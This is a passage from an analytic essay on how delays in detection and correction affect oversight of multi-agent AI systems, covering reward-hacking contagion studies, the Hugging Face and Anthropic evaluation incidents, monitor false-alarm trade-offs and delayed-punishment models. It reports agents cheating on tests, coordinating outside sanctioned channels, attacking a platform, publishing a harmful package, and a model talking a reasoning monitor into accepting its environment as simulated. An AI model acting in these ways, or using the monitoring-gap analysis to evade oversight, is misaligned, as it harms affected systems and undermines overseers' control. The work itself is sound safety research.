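Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating spreads step by step. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no agent's work carried a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12 per cent after the same three rounds.

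These figures allow a rough estimate of g, but only per round. A rise from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds is growth of about 40 per cent a round. At that rate, in the round-based version of the model, an overseer can control the behaviour only if its counts are at most two rounds old. If they are exactly two rounds old, it has to remove between 40 and 52 per cent of the observed excess each round.

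There are good reasons not to rely on that estimate. The rounds have no fixed length in hours, so the same figure could mean a limit of minutes or days. The planted cheater had only 6 neighbours among the 191 live agents in its network, about 3 per cent, so most of the first 11 per cent to cheat can't have copied from it. Some may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail, which raised cheating from zero to 14 per cent in a separate experiment. A rise of about six percentage points every round would fit the two endpoints as well as compound growth does. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem the networks worked on, so the growth rate, whatever it was, was specific to one task.

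Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also measured spread in steps from one agent to the next. They trained small models until they cheated on automated tests, then gave their code to clean models as reference material. When given five references from the more infectious of two sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74 per cent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 16 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.2 per cent. So the growth rate depends heavily on which models are in the population, and an operator who swaps one model for another may change the rate unintentionally.

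Their set-up also shows why cheating spreads more easily on difficult tasks. Suppose that each agent sees n references, that a small share s of all passing submissions are cheats, and that an agent who sees one cheat copies it with probability p. About n × s of the agents see a cheat, and a fraction p of those copy it. If honest attempts pass with probability u, the share of cheats among passing submissions at the next step is about (n × p/u) × s, so cheating grows if n × p is larger than u. On hard tasks u is low, so there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats, and even a weak tendency to copy can be enough for cheating to grow. This broadly matches what Hu and colleagues found. Cheating generally became less common along chains of agents on the full set of tasks but persisted in several chains on hard ones, and in one model it grew after the original source had left.

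Other work supports the mechanism but does not give a rate. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that agents pass on through ordinary messages, but that do not spread to agents that have been explicitly warned. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue that collective failure can emerge when spread outpaces correction. They gave agents half-finished work that was already heading towards a prohibited action, and between 40 and 95 per cent of the runs ended in harm, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. These figures measure how susceptible an agent is to one exposure, and the researchers did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak.

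### From action to detection to stopping

The best record of how fast bad behaviour grows in clock time comes from an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had begun exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened.

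Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted. After six hours, 76 had. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. These counts imply very different growth rates:

| Period | Growth rate per hour | Longest workable delay |
|---|---|---|
| First three hours | 1.3 | 45 minutes |
| Next three hours | 0.12 | 8 hours |
| From then to the end of 13 July | 0.024 | 42 hours |

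The last figure partly reflects OpenAI's launch of more agents on 10 and 11 July. It is also uncertain whether the agents were persuading one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents that find a board independently are an outside disturbance and shouldn't be counted in g. The table is therefore best read as a range of speeds an overseer might have had to match. Once the attack was under way, though, agents joined quickly, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part.

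The response came 11 days after the board appeared, a delay more than six times the longest limit in the table. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to begin stopping the evaluation runs. Much of the activity had already ended by then. Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

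It was also the second such board. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found incidents of its own when it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. The dates of all of them are:

| Episode | First action | First noticed | Stopped | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first board | 12 May | Late May | 4–5 July | No count published |
| OpenAI, second board | 8 July | 19 July | From 19 July | About 1,200 |
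| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 23 July | 23 July | 6 runs, one agent each |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Run long over | 1 run, one agent |

The delays arose in different parts of the loop. In OpenAI's first episode, the main delay came after detection. One team noticed agents using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about it. CyberScoop, a news site, reports that a monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June and that the run continued for another week, until the affected service failed on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. Erasing the board had reset the deviation to zero but left the growth rate largely unchanged.

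Anthropic acted quickly once it started reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations, but the review came months after the earliest incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all such evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents a day later. The earliest of these dated from April, and Anthropic's September 2026 assessment adds a fourth from January. According to the assessment, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A review months later can change future evaluations, but it can't correct a run that has already finished. Each run involved a single agent, so these incidents provide evidence about response times but not about how bad behaviour spreads.

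Much shorter delays are possible. In one of the incidents, the model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

Regulation is much slower. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, within 10 days if it may have caused a death, and within 2 days if it is a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission originally expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, and the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) describes a revised timetable with compliance work due in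 2027 and 2028.

Even if a regulator acted the moment a report arrived, a proportional rule with a 15-day delay could control only behaviour that takes more than about ten days to double. With a two-day delay, the limit is 33 hours. Both figures are optimistic, because the delay is counted from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, and Anthropic took months to become aware of its own. The deadlines still have a purpose, because although a slow loop can't replace faster ones, it can lower the growth rate, for instance by changing how companies build and test their systems, so that the faster loops have less to do.

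### What a faster decision costs in false alarms

OpenAI concluded from its incident that safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". But a quicker decision is based on fewer observations.

Suppose that violations in the marketplace occur independently at the normal rate of 200 an hour. An overseer that counts violations for an hour and raises an alarm at 250 will raise a false alarm by chance about once every four months. A second overseer that counts for only six minutes and raises an alarm at 25, which is the same hourly rate, will raise about three false alarms every two hours. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent for both, because violations cluster when agents copy one another.

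The second overseer can avoid this by waiting for a stronger signal. To have as few false alarms as the first, it needs a threshold of 41 violations in six minutes, or 410 an hour. It then ignores any excess below 210 an hour, whereas the first reacts to an excess of 50. If violations above the normal level grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per hour, going from 50 to 210 takes about seven hours, so the second overseer notices the problem much later. It notices sooner than the first only if the growth rate is above roughly 1.7 per hour, which means doubling about every 25 minutes.

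Counting for longer also makes the information older, because it is averaged over a longer period. A two-hour average is about one hour old when it is complete. If an overseer already has a four-hour delay and bad behaviour grows at 0.2 per hour, that extra hour raises the total delay to five hours and leaves no workable gain.

Anthropic's search for incidents is an example of this trade-off. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent. That search missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered 481 million transcripts. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those in a second stage, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If the first stage had triggered penalties directly, almost all of them would have applied to runs that had done nothing comparable. Haste also affected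 the diagnosis. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had decided that this was too generous to the models.

Smaller systems have the same problem. When Vaid's first automatic detector flagged a cheat, it was correct about 78 per cent of the time, so acting on every flag immediately would have punished an honest agent in more than one case out of five. After a revision, it was correct at least 99 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues found that a separate AI reviewer let fewer cheats through but also rejected some genuine solutions. Article 73 partly addresses this problem by letting a provider send an incomplete first report and fill in the details later.

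A slower check can be less accurate than a faster one. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the recorded incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

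## Agents that react to an outdated enforcement signal

The agents described so far drift, copy one another, or move when the overseer pushes them, but they don't choose how to act. An agent that gains from breaking a rule has a reason to break it when it can tell that enforcement is lax. Itkin's May 2026 study, *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, includes the choice of whether to break a rule in both its equation and its simulation.

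### Temptation against late punishment

Let *x* be the share of agents that break the rules. Itkin's equation is

*x*′(t) = *x*(t) × (1 − *x*(t)) × [a − C × p(*x*(t − D))].

The bracket is the average payoff to breaking the rules. A rule-breaker gains a, and with probability p it receives a punishment that lowers its payoff by C. The overseer sets p according to the share of rule-breakers one delay, D, earlier. Rule-breaking spreads while a is larger than C × p and declines while a is smaller.

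The factor *x*(1 − *x*) comes from imitation. If agents compare themselves with others at random, it is the chance that an agent of one kind meets one of the other kind and can copy it, so change is slow when nearly all agents behave alike. Without the delay, the equation is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory, which describes how the more profitable of two strategies spreads.

The chance of punishment follows an S-shaped curve,

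p(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(*x* − m))).

The probability of punishment passes one half at the threshold m. Here k is the sharpness of enforcement, though it stood for the gain in earlier equations. When k is large, the probability jumps from near zero below the threshold to near one above it.

The population is at equilibrium when temptation and expected punishment cancel, so that p(*x*\*) = a/C. To see whether it returns there after a shock, write *u* for the distance from *x*\*. For small *u*, the bracket is about −C × p′(*x*\*) × *u*(t − D), where p′(*x*\*) is the slope of the curve at equilibrium, and the factor in front is about *x*\*(1 − *x*\*). That leaves

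*u*′(t) = −G × *u*(t − D), with G = C × *x*\*(1 − *x*\*) × p′(*x*\*).

This is the plain delay equation with gain G, which settles only if gain times delay is below π/2. The critical delay is therefore

π / (2 C *x*\*(1 − *x*\*) p′(*x*\*)).

There is no self-correction to help. Near the equilibrium, everything that pulls the population back passes through the old count.

Itkin's main case has a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and a threshold of 0.72. The chance of punishment at equilibrium is 2/7, or about 0.286. The curve reaches that value at *x*\* = 0.72 + ln(0.4)/10 = 0.628. Its slope there is 10 × 0.286 × 0.714 = 2.04. The gain is therefore 7 × 0.628 × 0.372 × 2.04 = 3.34, and the critical delay is 1.571/3.34 = 0.47. Both results agree with the paper. The time unit has no fixed length, but the number of rule-breakers doubles every 0.35 units while they are rare and unpunished, so the critical delay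 is about 1.4 doubling times.

Changing one setting at a time gives:

| Setting | Rule-breakers at equilibrium | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Itkin's case | 63% | 0.47 |
| Sharpness doubled to 20 | 67% | 0.25 |
| Sharpness halved to 5 | 54% | 0.88 |
| Punishment doubled to 14 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.20 | 11% | 1.14 |

Harsher punishment reduces rule-breaking but leaves less room for delay. In this example, a gentler enforcement curve reduces rule-breaking and leaves more room for delay, but that is partly due to the values chosen. Punishment only has to reach a probability of 0.286, and a gentler curve reaches that level further below the threshold. If a were more than half of C, a gentler curve would increase the share of rule-breakers.

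### From a steady share to a cycle

The University of Arizona lecture notes *Hopf bifurcations and delay differential equations* describe two common ways an equilibrium can lose its stability. In one, a single real solution λ turns positive and the system moves away from the equilibrium in one direction. In the other, the real parts of a pair of complex solutions turn positive together, and the system oscillates around the equilibrium in growing swings. This second change is the usual sign of a *Hopf bifurcation*, where a steady state gives way to a cycle. Itkin's population reaches that point when the delay passes 0.47.

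The nonlinear terms determine what happens to the swings. In a *supercritical* bifurcation, a small stable cycle appears just past the threshold and widens as the delay grows. In a *subcritical* bifurcation, there is no small stable cycle just past the threshold, so the system may jump straight to large swings. Even below the threshold, a large enough shock can drive it away from equilibrium. Itkin proves that the bifurcation is supercritical for every S-shaped curve of this form that has an equilibrium between zero and one. The proof reduces the equation, near the threshold, to a formula for how the size of a swing changes, and shows that the coefficient that determines the type of bifurcation is always negative.

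Itkin sums this up as bounded oscillation rather than explosive growth. The share of rule-breakers would stay between zero and one in any case, because the factor *x*(1 − *x*) is zero at both ends, but the proof also shows that the cycles start small. Their size grows with the square root of the excess delay. In the main case, Itkin's formulas give swings of about 3.5 percentage points either side of 63 per cent when the delay is 1 per cent too long, and about 7 points when it is 4 per cent too long.

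This is much less reassuring when the delay is far past the threshold. Itkin integrated the equation for delays of up to four times the critical delay. At four times the critical delay, the share swings between less than 1 per cent and about 98 per cent.

Delay can raise or lower the average share of rule-breakers, but it does not change the average chance of punishment. Dividing the equation by *x*(1 − *x*) turns its left side into the rate of change of ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). That quantity returns to its starting value after each full cycle, so the bracket must average zero, and the average chance of punishment must equal a/C at any delay. The average share of rule-breakers falls from 63 per cent at equilibrium to about 39 per cent at four times the critical delay. With the threshold at 0.20, it instead rises from 11 per cent at equilibrium towards 19 per cent at very long delays. Most overseers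 would presumably want to act before rule-breaking is common, so the lower threshold is probably the more relevant case. With either threshold, every agent would end up breaking the rules if there were no punishment, so even badly timed enforcement keeps the average share lower than no enforcement would.

### Three kinds of agent on a network

The equation assumes one large population that mixes freely. For the simulation, Itkin placed 240 agents on a network of six communities, with many links inside each community and few between them. At every step, each agent chooses a loyal, moderate or radical action. More radical actions bring larger rewards, especially if the agent's neighbours are active too, but also larger penalties if the agent is punished. The overseer averages the agents' activity into an alarm, giving more weight to agents that are easier to detect. The chance of punishment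 again follows an S-shaped curve, but it depends on the alarm from D steps earlier.

Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents choose at random at every step, whatever the overseer does. They choose the loyal action 65 per cent of the time, the moderate one 27 per cent and the radical one 8 per cent. Reactive agents follow a threshold rule based on the outdated alarm, their neighbours and any punishment they have just received. They keep no memory from one step to the next. Q-learning agents keep a table of how much reward each action has brought in each of 36 situations, and update it after every step. They choose a random action 8 per cent of the time and otherwise the one with the best record.

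Each run lasted 500 steps, and each condition had 50 runs. Itkin called a run a "runaway" if more than 40 per cent of agents chose the radical action at any point in its second half.

| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents show most clearly that delay alone can cause instability. All 50 of their runs were stable without a delay. In a finer sweep, 90 per cent of runs were stable at a delay of two steps, and 62 per cent ran away at three.

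It makes sense for these agents to react to an alarm that reflects past behaviour, because the overseer uses the same alarm to set today's punishments. When the alarm is low, the current risk of punishment is also low, so many agents break the rules at once. Enforcement stays light until the overseer registers their activity some steps later. The alarm then rises and the agents stop together, but punishment stays heavy for a while afterwards.

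Converting the three steps into the equation's 0.47 time units would be wrong. The stability margin shrank steadily as Itkin solved the equation in larger time increments. With increments of a whole time unit, the gain of 3.34 per increment exceeds the limit of 2 that applies even without a delay, so the population would never settle.

### Reactivity, memory and the 40 per cent line

Itkin concludes that agents cause instability by reacting without memory, and that learning reduces this effect. The experiment provides stronger evidence for the role of reacting than for the role of memory.

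The fixed agents add little to either. Their zeros are guaranteed by design, because their choices don't depend on the alarm and so a delay has no feedback loop to disturb. At any step, about 19 of the 240 agents choose the radical action, give or take four, and a runaway needs more than 96. An overseer also can't correct these agents, even with prompt punishment, so their immunity to delay is hardly something to aim for.

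Delay made the learners less stable, but many of their runs were unstable before Itkin added any. In a separate sweep with sharper enforcement (k = 20), only 46 per cent of the learners' runs were stable at zero delay, while 44 per cent oscillated and 10 per cent ran away. The runaway rate then rose steadily to 72 per cent at a delay of 30 steps, with no clear threshold. Itkin reasonably takes this gradual rise as a warning that an institution near its limit may see only slowly worsening swings that look like normal fluctuation.

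Itkin suggests that learners do better than reactive agents because their tables keep a record of past punishments, which makes them slower to exploit every lull. That is plausible, but the two kinds of agent differ in more than memory. The reactive agents all follow one hand-written rule and see the same alarm, so they tend to move together. Each learner has its own table, built from its own history, and makes some choices at random. Either difference could keep learners from all rushing to exploit a lull at once. Itkin also reports that the tables settle within 100 to 200 steps, before the half of the run that counts toward the results. From then on, a learner mostly responds the same way to the same situation, which is close to what a reactive agent does. A fairer test would give reactive agents varied thresholds in one condition and a running average of past alarms in another.

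Memory might not help agents that react to an outdated enforcement signal. A running average lowers an agent's gain, but it also makes the agent rely on older information. *Consensus-Breaking Global Hopf Bifurcation in Memory-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Crane, 2026) analyses how agreement gives way to periodic behaviour in groups whose memory turns their equations into delay equations.

The word "runaway" also sounds worse than what it measures, because a run counts as one if the share of radical agents exceeds 40 per cent at a single step. In none of these runs did the average share in the second half exceed 30 per cent. The rates also depend on the threshold Itkin chose. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, the rate is 100 per cent with a threshold of 30 per cent and 64 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent. The order of the three kinds of agent deserves much more trust than any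 single percentage, because it stayed the same when the threshold changed and in a denser network, although 27 per cent of the reactive agents' runs in that network ran away with no delay at all.

A learner in the simulation also observes only four coarse facts: how active its neighbours are, how high the old alarm is, whether it has just been punished, and whether it links two communities. It can't read a policy, discuss enforcement with other agents or work out that the alarm is old. Language-model agents might do all of that, which could help or hurt. Itkin expects any system that reacts only to current signals to be vulnerable, even a sophisticated one. If so, a capable model that starts every task with a blank context would be vulnerable too, because it would have only current signals to react to, but the simulation doesn't test this.

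### Sharper enforcement and a regulator that learns

The formula for the critical delay gives a smaller value when enforcement is sharper. Itkin tested this prediction on learners with the delay fixed at 15 steps.

| Sharpness k | Runs that ran away | Runs that oscillated | Runs that stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 14% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 56% |
| 7 | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| 10 | 52% | 22% | 26% |
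| 20 | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| 40 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

Most of the change comes between 3 and 10. Above 10, the differences could be due to chance, given 50 runs. At the gentlest setting, the runaway rate is not much above the 10 per cent that learners showed elsewhere with no delay, so a gradual response seems to remove most of the harm from delay in this population. Trading halts offer some evidence on whether abrupt enforcement has similar effects in real markets.

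Itkin also replaced the fixed overseer with one that learns. This overseer could set the force of punishment anywhere from zero to 2.5 times the standard level. Its reward fell as the share of radical agents rose and, slightly, as it used more force. It received the same outdated alarm as the fixed overseer. At a delay of six steps, the runaway rate fell from 32 to 20 per cent, but the share of oscillating runs rose from 32 to 40 per cent.

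Itkin suggests that the regulator may turn large swings into smaller ones without restoring stability, and rightly presents this as exploratory. Runaway runs fell from 16 to 10, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 29 percentage points to an increase of about 5. Even if the reduction is real, it might come from heavier punishment rather than better timing, since Itkin did not compare the regulator with a fixed overseer at a higher force. A learning regulator also means that both sides adapt. Omelchenko (2026), in *Implementation Filters and Delay-Budget Instability in Coupled Replicator--Mutator Dynamics*, models that kind of contest directly, with two populations that keep shifting effort between methods, see each other's choices late, and need further time to carry out their own decisions.

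### Evolutionary games in which delay does harm, and some in which it doesn't

Alboszta and Miękisz, in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, trace the basic result on delayed replicator equations to Tao and Wang, who in 1997 studied two strategies that each do better when rare. In their model, players imitate whichever strategy earned more, but they judge by old payoffs. The mix of strategies is stable up to a critical delay and oscillates beyond it.

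Itkin's formula gives Tao and Wang's critical delay when the payoff difference is a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve. Wesson, Rand and Rand analysed the Hopf bifurcation in this family of two-strategy equations in 2016, and Itkin extends their work from payoffs that players give one another to punishment by an institution. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) finds that a stable cycle can still appear as the mean delay grows when delays are uncertain instead of all the same length. The equations assume an infinite population, but *Stochasticity and Time Delays in Evolutionary Games* (2011) reports stable cycles in two of three models with a finite number of players.

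Yet the effect of a delay on the same game can depend on where the delay occurs. Suppose each player earns 1 for meeting the other strategy and 0 for meeting its own, so that the equilibrium is an even split. If players imitate based on old payoffs, the split is stable only for delays below π, or about 3.14 time units. Alboszta and Miękisz also considered a version without imitation, in which new players inherit the strategy of parents who played some time ago, and the number of new players depends on what the parents earned. In that version, the even split is stable at any delay.

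If a share *x* of the parents played A, each of them earned 1 − *x*, so the number of A-children is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). The B-parents, a share 1 − *x*, earned *x* each, so they have the same number of children. Every new generation is therefore half A and half B, however old the information behind it, and the population can only move closer to an even split. In other games of this type, the mix of newborns isn't exactly at equilibrium, but it is never further from equilibrium than the parents' mix was and never on the other side of it. Alboszta and Miękisz prove that this is enough for stability.

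For an overseer, this is the difference between pushing today's population by an amount based on an old count and replacing part of it with a corrected version of the old population. Suppose a marketplace has a target of 200 violations, an old count of 300 and a current count of 201. A push of 50 would reduce violations to 151. If the overseer instead swapped some agents each hour for copies set to produce 250 violations, halfway from the old count to the target, the count would rise slightly. That rise is unwanted, but replacement can't make the count overshoot below 200. In the earlier delay equations, replacement adds an undelayed pull at least as strong as the delayed one.

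Outdated information can also make a system more stable. *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* (Iijima, 2011) finds that in games where players do best by differing from the crowd, a small probability of delay can stabilise the equilibrium, while a large one can destabilise it. Suppose a population responds to any deviation from equilibrium by moving to the opposite side, 1.5 times as far away. If everyone reacts to the current round, each swing is 1.5 times the last. If a fifth of the players react to the previous round instead, they partly offset the others, and the swings eventually shrink by about 15 per cent a round. If four-fifths do, the swings grow again. Itkin cites a 2012 paper by Iijima for delayed dynamics that remain stable, and accepts that the harm from delay depends on the model.

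The benefit in this example comes from breaking up a simultaneous reaction, so it doesn't apply to Itkin's reactive agents, which are stable when the alarm is up to date. It might apply to a population that overreacts to current information, such as agents that all read the same live dashboard and respond at once.

The effect of a delay also depends on where it occurs. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary games with two species and delayed reciprocity*, found that a delay in interactions between two species changed only how long they took to converge, whereas a delay in interactions within a species could make them oscillate. In *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021), each strategy has its own delay, and these delays shift the equilibrium. If the same holds for oversight, catching one kind of violation later than another could change the mix of violations,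 and the operator might not see any oscillation that would reveal the change.

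## Late correction in networks of language models

Groups of language models often work by discussion. Several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, while a verifier looks up evidence and posts corrections. This lookup takes time, so the agents may have changed an answer before its correction arrives. Itkin studies this situation in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which first appeared in June 2026. The revision of 16 September corrects the experiments and withdraws several of the June claims.

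### Neighbours, a verifier and a constant pull

In Itkin's model each agent's belief is a single number, and its error *e* is the difference between that number and the truth. A few agents, the correctors, have direct access to evidence and always hold the true value. Every other agent i updates its error each round by

*e*ᵢ(t+1) = *e*ᵢ(t) − η × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (*e*ᵢ(t) − *e*ⱼ(t)) − ηκ × *e*ᵢ(t−d) + ηgᵢ.

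The first term carries the current error into the next round. The sum represents the discussion. Agent i moves towards each neighbour j in proportion to the weight wᵢⱼ of the link between them, and η sets the step size. A corrector is a neighbour whose error is always zero, so a link to one pulls an agent towards the truth. The next term represents the verifier, which pushes every agent against the error it had d rounds ago, with strength κ. As in the earlier equation for correction in rounds, the verifier subtracts a fraction *b* of the old error each round, and here *b* = ηκ. The last term, gᵢ, is a constant pull from faulty agents towards a false claim. It affects where the group settles but not whether it settles.

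### Shared error and disagreement

With many agents, the problem splits into separate equations, even though each agent's error depends on the others'. Each equation describes one pattern of errors across the agents, and these patterns don't affect one another.

Two agents are enough to show how. Suppose that each round A and B both move a tenth of the way towards each other and a tenth of the way towards a corrector. A starts with an error of 100 and B with none. That is the same as a shared error of 50 plus a disagreement that puts A 50 above the average and B 50 below it. After one round without a verifier, A is at 80 and B at 10. The shared error is now 45, which is 0.9 of what it was, and the disagreement is 35, or 0.7 of what it was. The two patterns will go on shrinking by those factors whatever their starting sizes. The verifier pushes all agents with equal strength, so it doesn't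 mix the patterns either, and each one obeys

*x*(t+1) = c × *x*(t) − b × *x*(t−d),

where c is its own carry-over. This is the equation for the marketplace, with its known ceiling on b. Mathematicians call the patterns *modes*. In a larger network they are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the grounded Laplacian, which records the links between the agents and their links to correctors. The whole group settles only if every mode does.

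For a verifier that works from answers two rounds old, the two agents have these limits:

| Mode | Pull from discussion | Ceiling on b, discussion immediate | Ceiling on b, discussion also two rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Disagreement | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

When discussion is immediate, the slowest mode, the shared error, limits how strongly the verifier can correct. Discussion damps the swings caused by late verification because it responds to the current error, but it has the least effect on an error that everyone shares. When discussion is as late as verification, the fastest mode, disagreement, sets the limit, because the mistimed correction from discussion adds to the verifier's. At this delay the network can tolerate a total correction strength of 0.618. Discussion already applies 0.3 to the disagreement, which leaves 0.32 for the verifier.

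Late discussion can cause growing swings even without a verifier. In one of Itkin's examples, discussion removes about 74 per cent of a disagreement each round if the agents react to current beliefs. If they react to beliefs two rounds old, the swings grow by about 5 per cent a round.

That result depends on how delayed agents update their beliefs. In the model, a delayed agent compares its own old belief with its neighbours' old beliefs and applies the difference to its current belief. If it instead averaged its current belief with its neighbours' old ones, its new belief would stay within the range of beliefs that agents had recently held, and discussion alone couldn't make the swings grow. Itkin cites a convergence result by Yao and Li for a rule of this second kind. A language model usually has access to its own latest answer, so the second rule may be closer to practice.

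The split into modes also requires that influence be mutual and that the verifier treat all agents alike. A lead agent that others obey breaks the first condition, and a verifier that checks some agents harder than others generally breaks the second. Overreaction also changes the limit. If half of a disagreement comes back with the opposite sign each round, the limit for a verifier two rounds late is 0.5, and at that limit the error flips sign every round.

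Stubborn agents keep the group wrong but make it slightly more tolerant of delay, a double effect that the constant pull g leaves out. If A and B each also move a tenth of the way towards a third agent that never changes its wrong answer, the carry-over of their shared error falls from 0.9 to 0.8. With immediate discussion, the verifier's ceiling rises from 0.65 to 0.68. Language models may have a similar source of stubbornness within themselves. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, argue that classical opinion models capture the pull of the group but miss the pull of an agent's own internal belief. A fixed internal belief would have the same effect in the equation as a stubborn neighbour, so an opinion model fitted without it could get both the stability limit and the final answer wrong.

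### Five verifiers that are safe one at a time

An operator worried about false claims may add more verifiers. If they all correct the same agents with the same delay, their gains add, because the equation contains only the total correction based on the error from d rounds ago. The next table shows verifiers that each subtract 15 per cent of the error from two rounds ago. It leaves out discussion and correctors, so the ceiling on the combined gain is 0.618.

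| Verifiers | Combined gain | Rounds between peaks | Each peak relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | no visible swings | – |
| 2 | 0.30 | 14 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 11 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 9.5 | 1.7 |

Each of the five verifiers would easily pass a test on its own. With four together, the system barely settles, and adding the fifth makes the swings grow. If five teams each built one, a review of any single verifier would find no mistake.

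The operator can fix this without removing a verifier. If the five verifiers took turns, so that each agent received one correction per round, the gain would return to 0.15. Speeding up one verifier so that it acts on the current round also works. This lowers the carry-over to 0.85, which raises the ceiling for the other four to 0.66, just above their combined gain of 0.60.

Itkin concluded in June that a network is least stable when discussion and verification have the same delay. That holds when the alternative is faster discussion with the same verifier, as in the table for A and B. According to the September version, equal delays are not always the worst. Suppose discussion removes a tenth of an error each round and the verifier removes eight-tenths. If both act on beliefs one round old, their combined gain is 0.9, below the ceiling of 1 for that delay, so the error dies out. If discussion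 becomes immediate and verification is delayed by two rounds, the total delay is unchanged, but the verifier's ceiling falls to 0.65. Its gain is still 0.8, so the swings in the error grow. An engineer could cause this change by giving agents priority over the verifier in a shared queue.

### Where to place correctors

Itkin also asks which agents to pair with a limited number of correctors. The proposed greedy method adds one corrector at a time, always where it most improves a measure called coherence. Each corrector improves coherence less when others are already in place, so a standard theorem guarantees that the greedy method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible improvement.

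Coherence is the sum, over all modes, of the reciprocal of the strength with which discussion and correction pull each mode towards the truth. It treats every pull as immediate, so a guarantee about coherence can't guarantee stability when there is a delay. For example, doubling A's and B's links to the corrector improves coherence, but its effect on the verifier's ceiling depends on how old the discussion is. The ceiling rises from 0.65 to 0.68 if discussion is immediate and falls from 0.32 to 0.22 if discussion is two rounds old. The September version adds that good coherence also doesn't guarantee a small average squared error under a constant false pull.

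The greedy method's advantage over simpler methods may also be modest. In the June version's example, eight correctors spread over three clusters of five agents reduced the measure from 9.1 to 2.3 with greedy placement, to 2.5 with random placement, and only to 2.9 when placed at the agents with the most links.

### Numeric debates with an imposed correction

To test the effect of delay on real models, Itkin had language-model agents debate eight questions with numerical answers. In each round, an outside program that had the true values measured the error in the group's estimate from some rounds earlier and gave the agents a correction equal to half of that error. Itkin compared no delay with a delay of five rounds. At this gain of one half, the equation predicts that the error halves every round with no delay. With a delay of five rounds, the gain is above the ceiling of 0.285, so the swings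 should grow.

The error varied more at the longer delay in five of the six models tested. For Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the variability rose from 0.055 to 0.265, measured against a scale set for each question. The June version had mislabelled the same delays as one and six rounds because the program looked up the wrong entry in its history. The correction doesn't change the prediction that the shorter delay is stable and the longer one unstable. But the June version presented these runs as a successful test of a prediction fixed in advance, while the September version describes the comparison across all runs as exploratory.

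The result is weaker evidence about verification than it may seem. Suppose the true value is 100, and the group's estimate was 140 five rounds ago but is now exactly 100. The program tells the agents to go down by 20. If they obey, they land on 80 because the instruction contained the overshoot. A few lines of code that subtracted 20 would have landed there too. The experiment therefore shows that language models will pass on an outdated correction calculated for them, which is useful to know because they might have ignored it.

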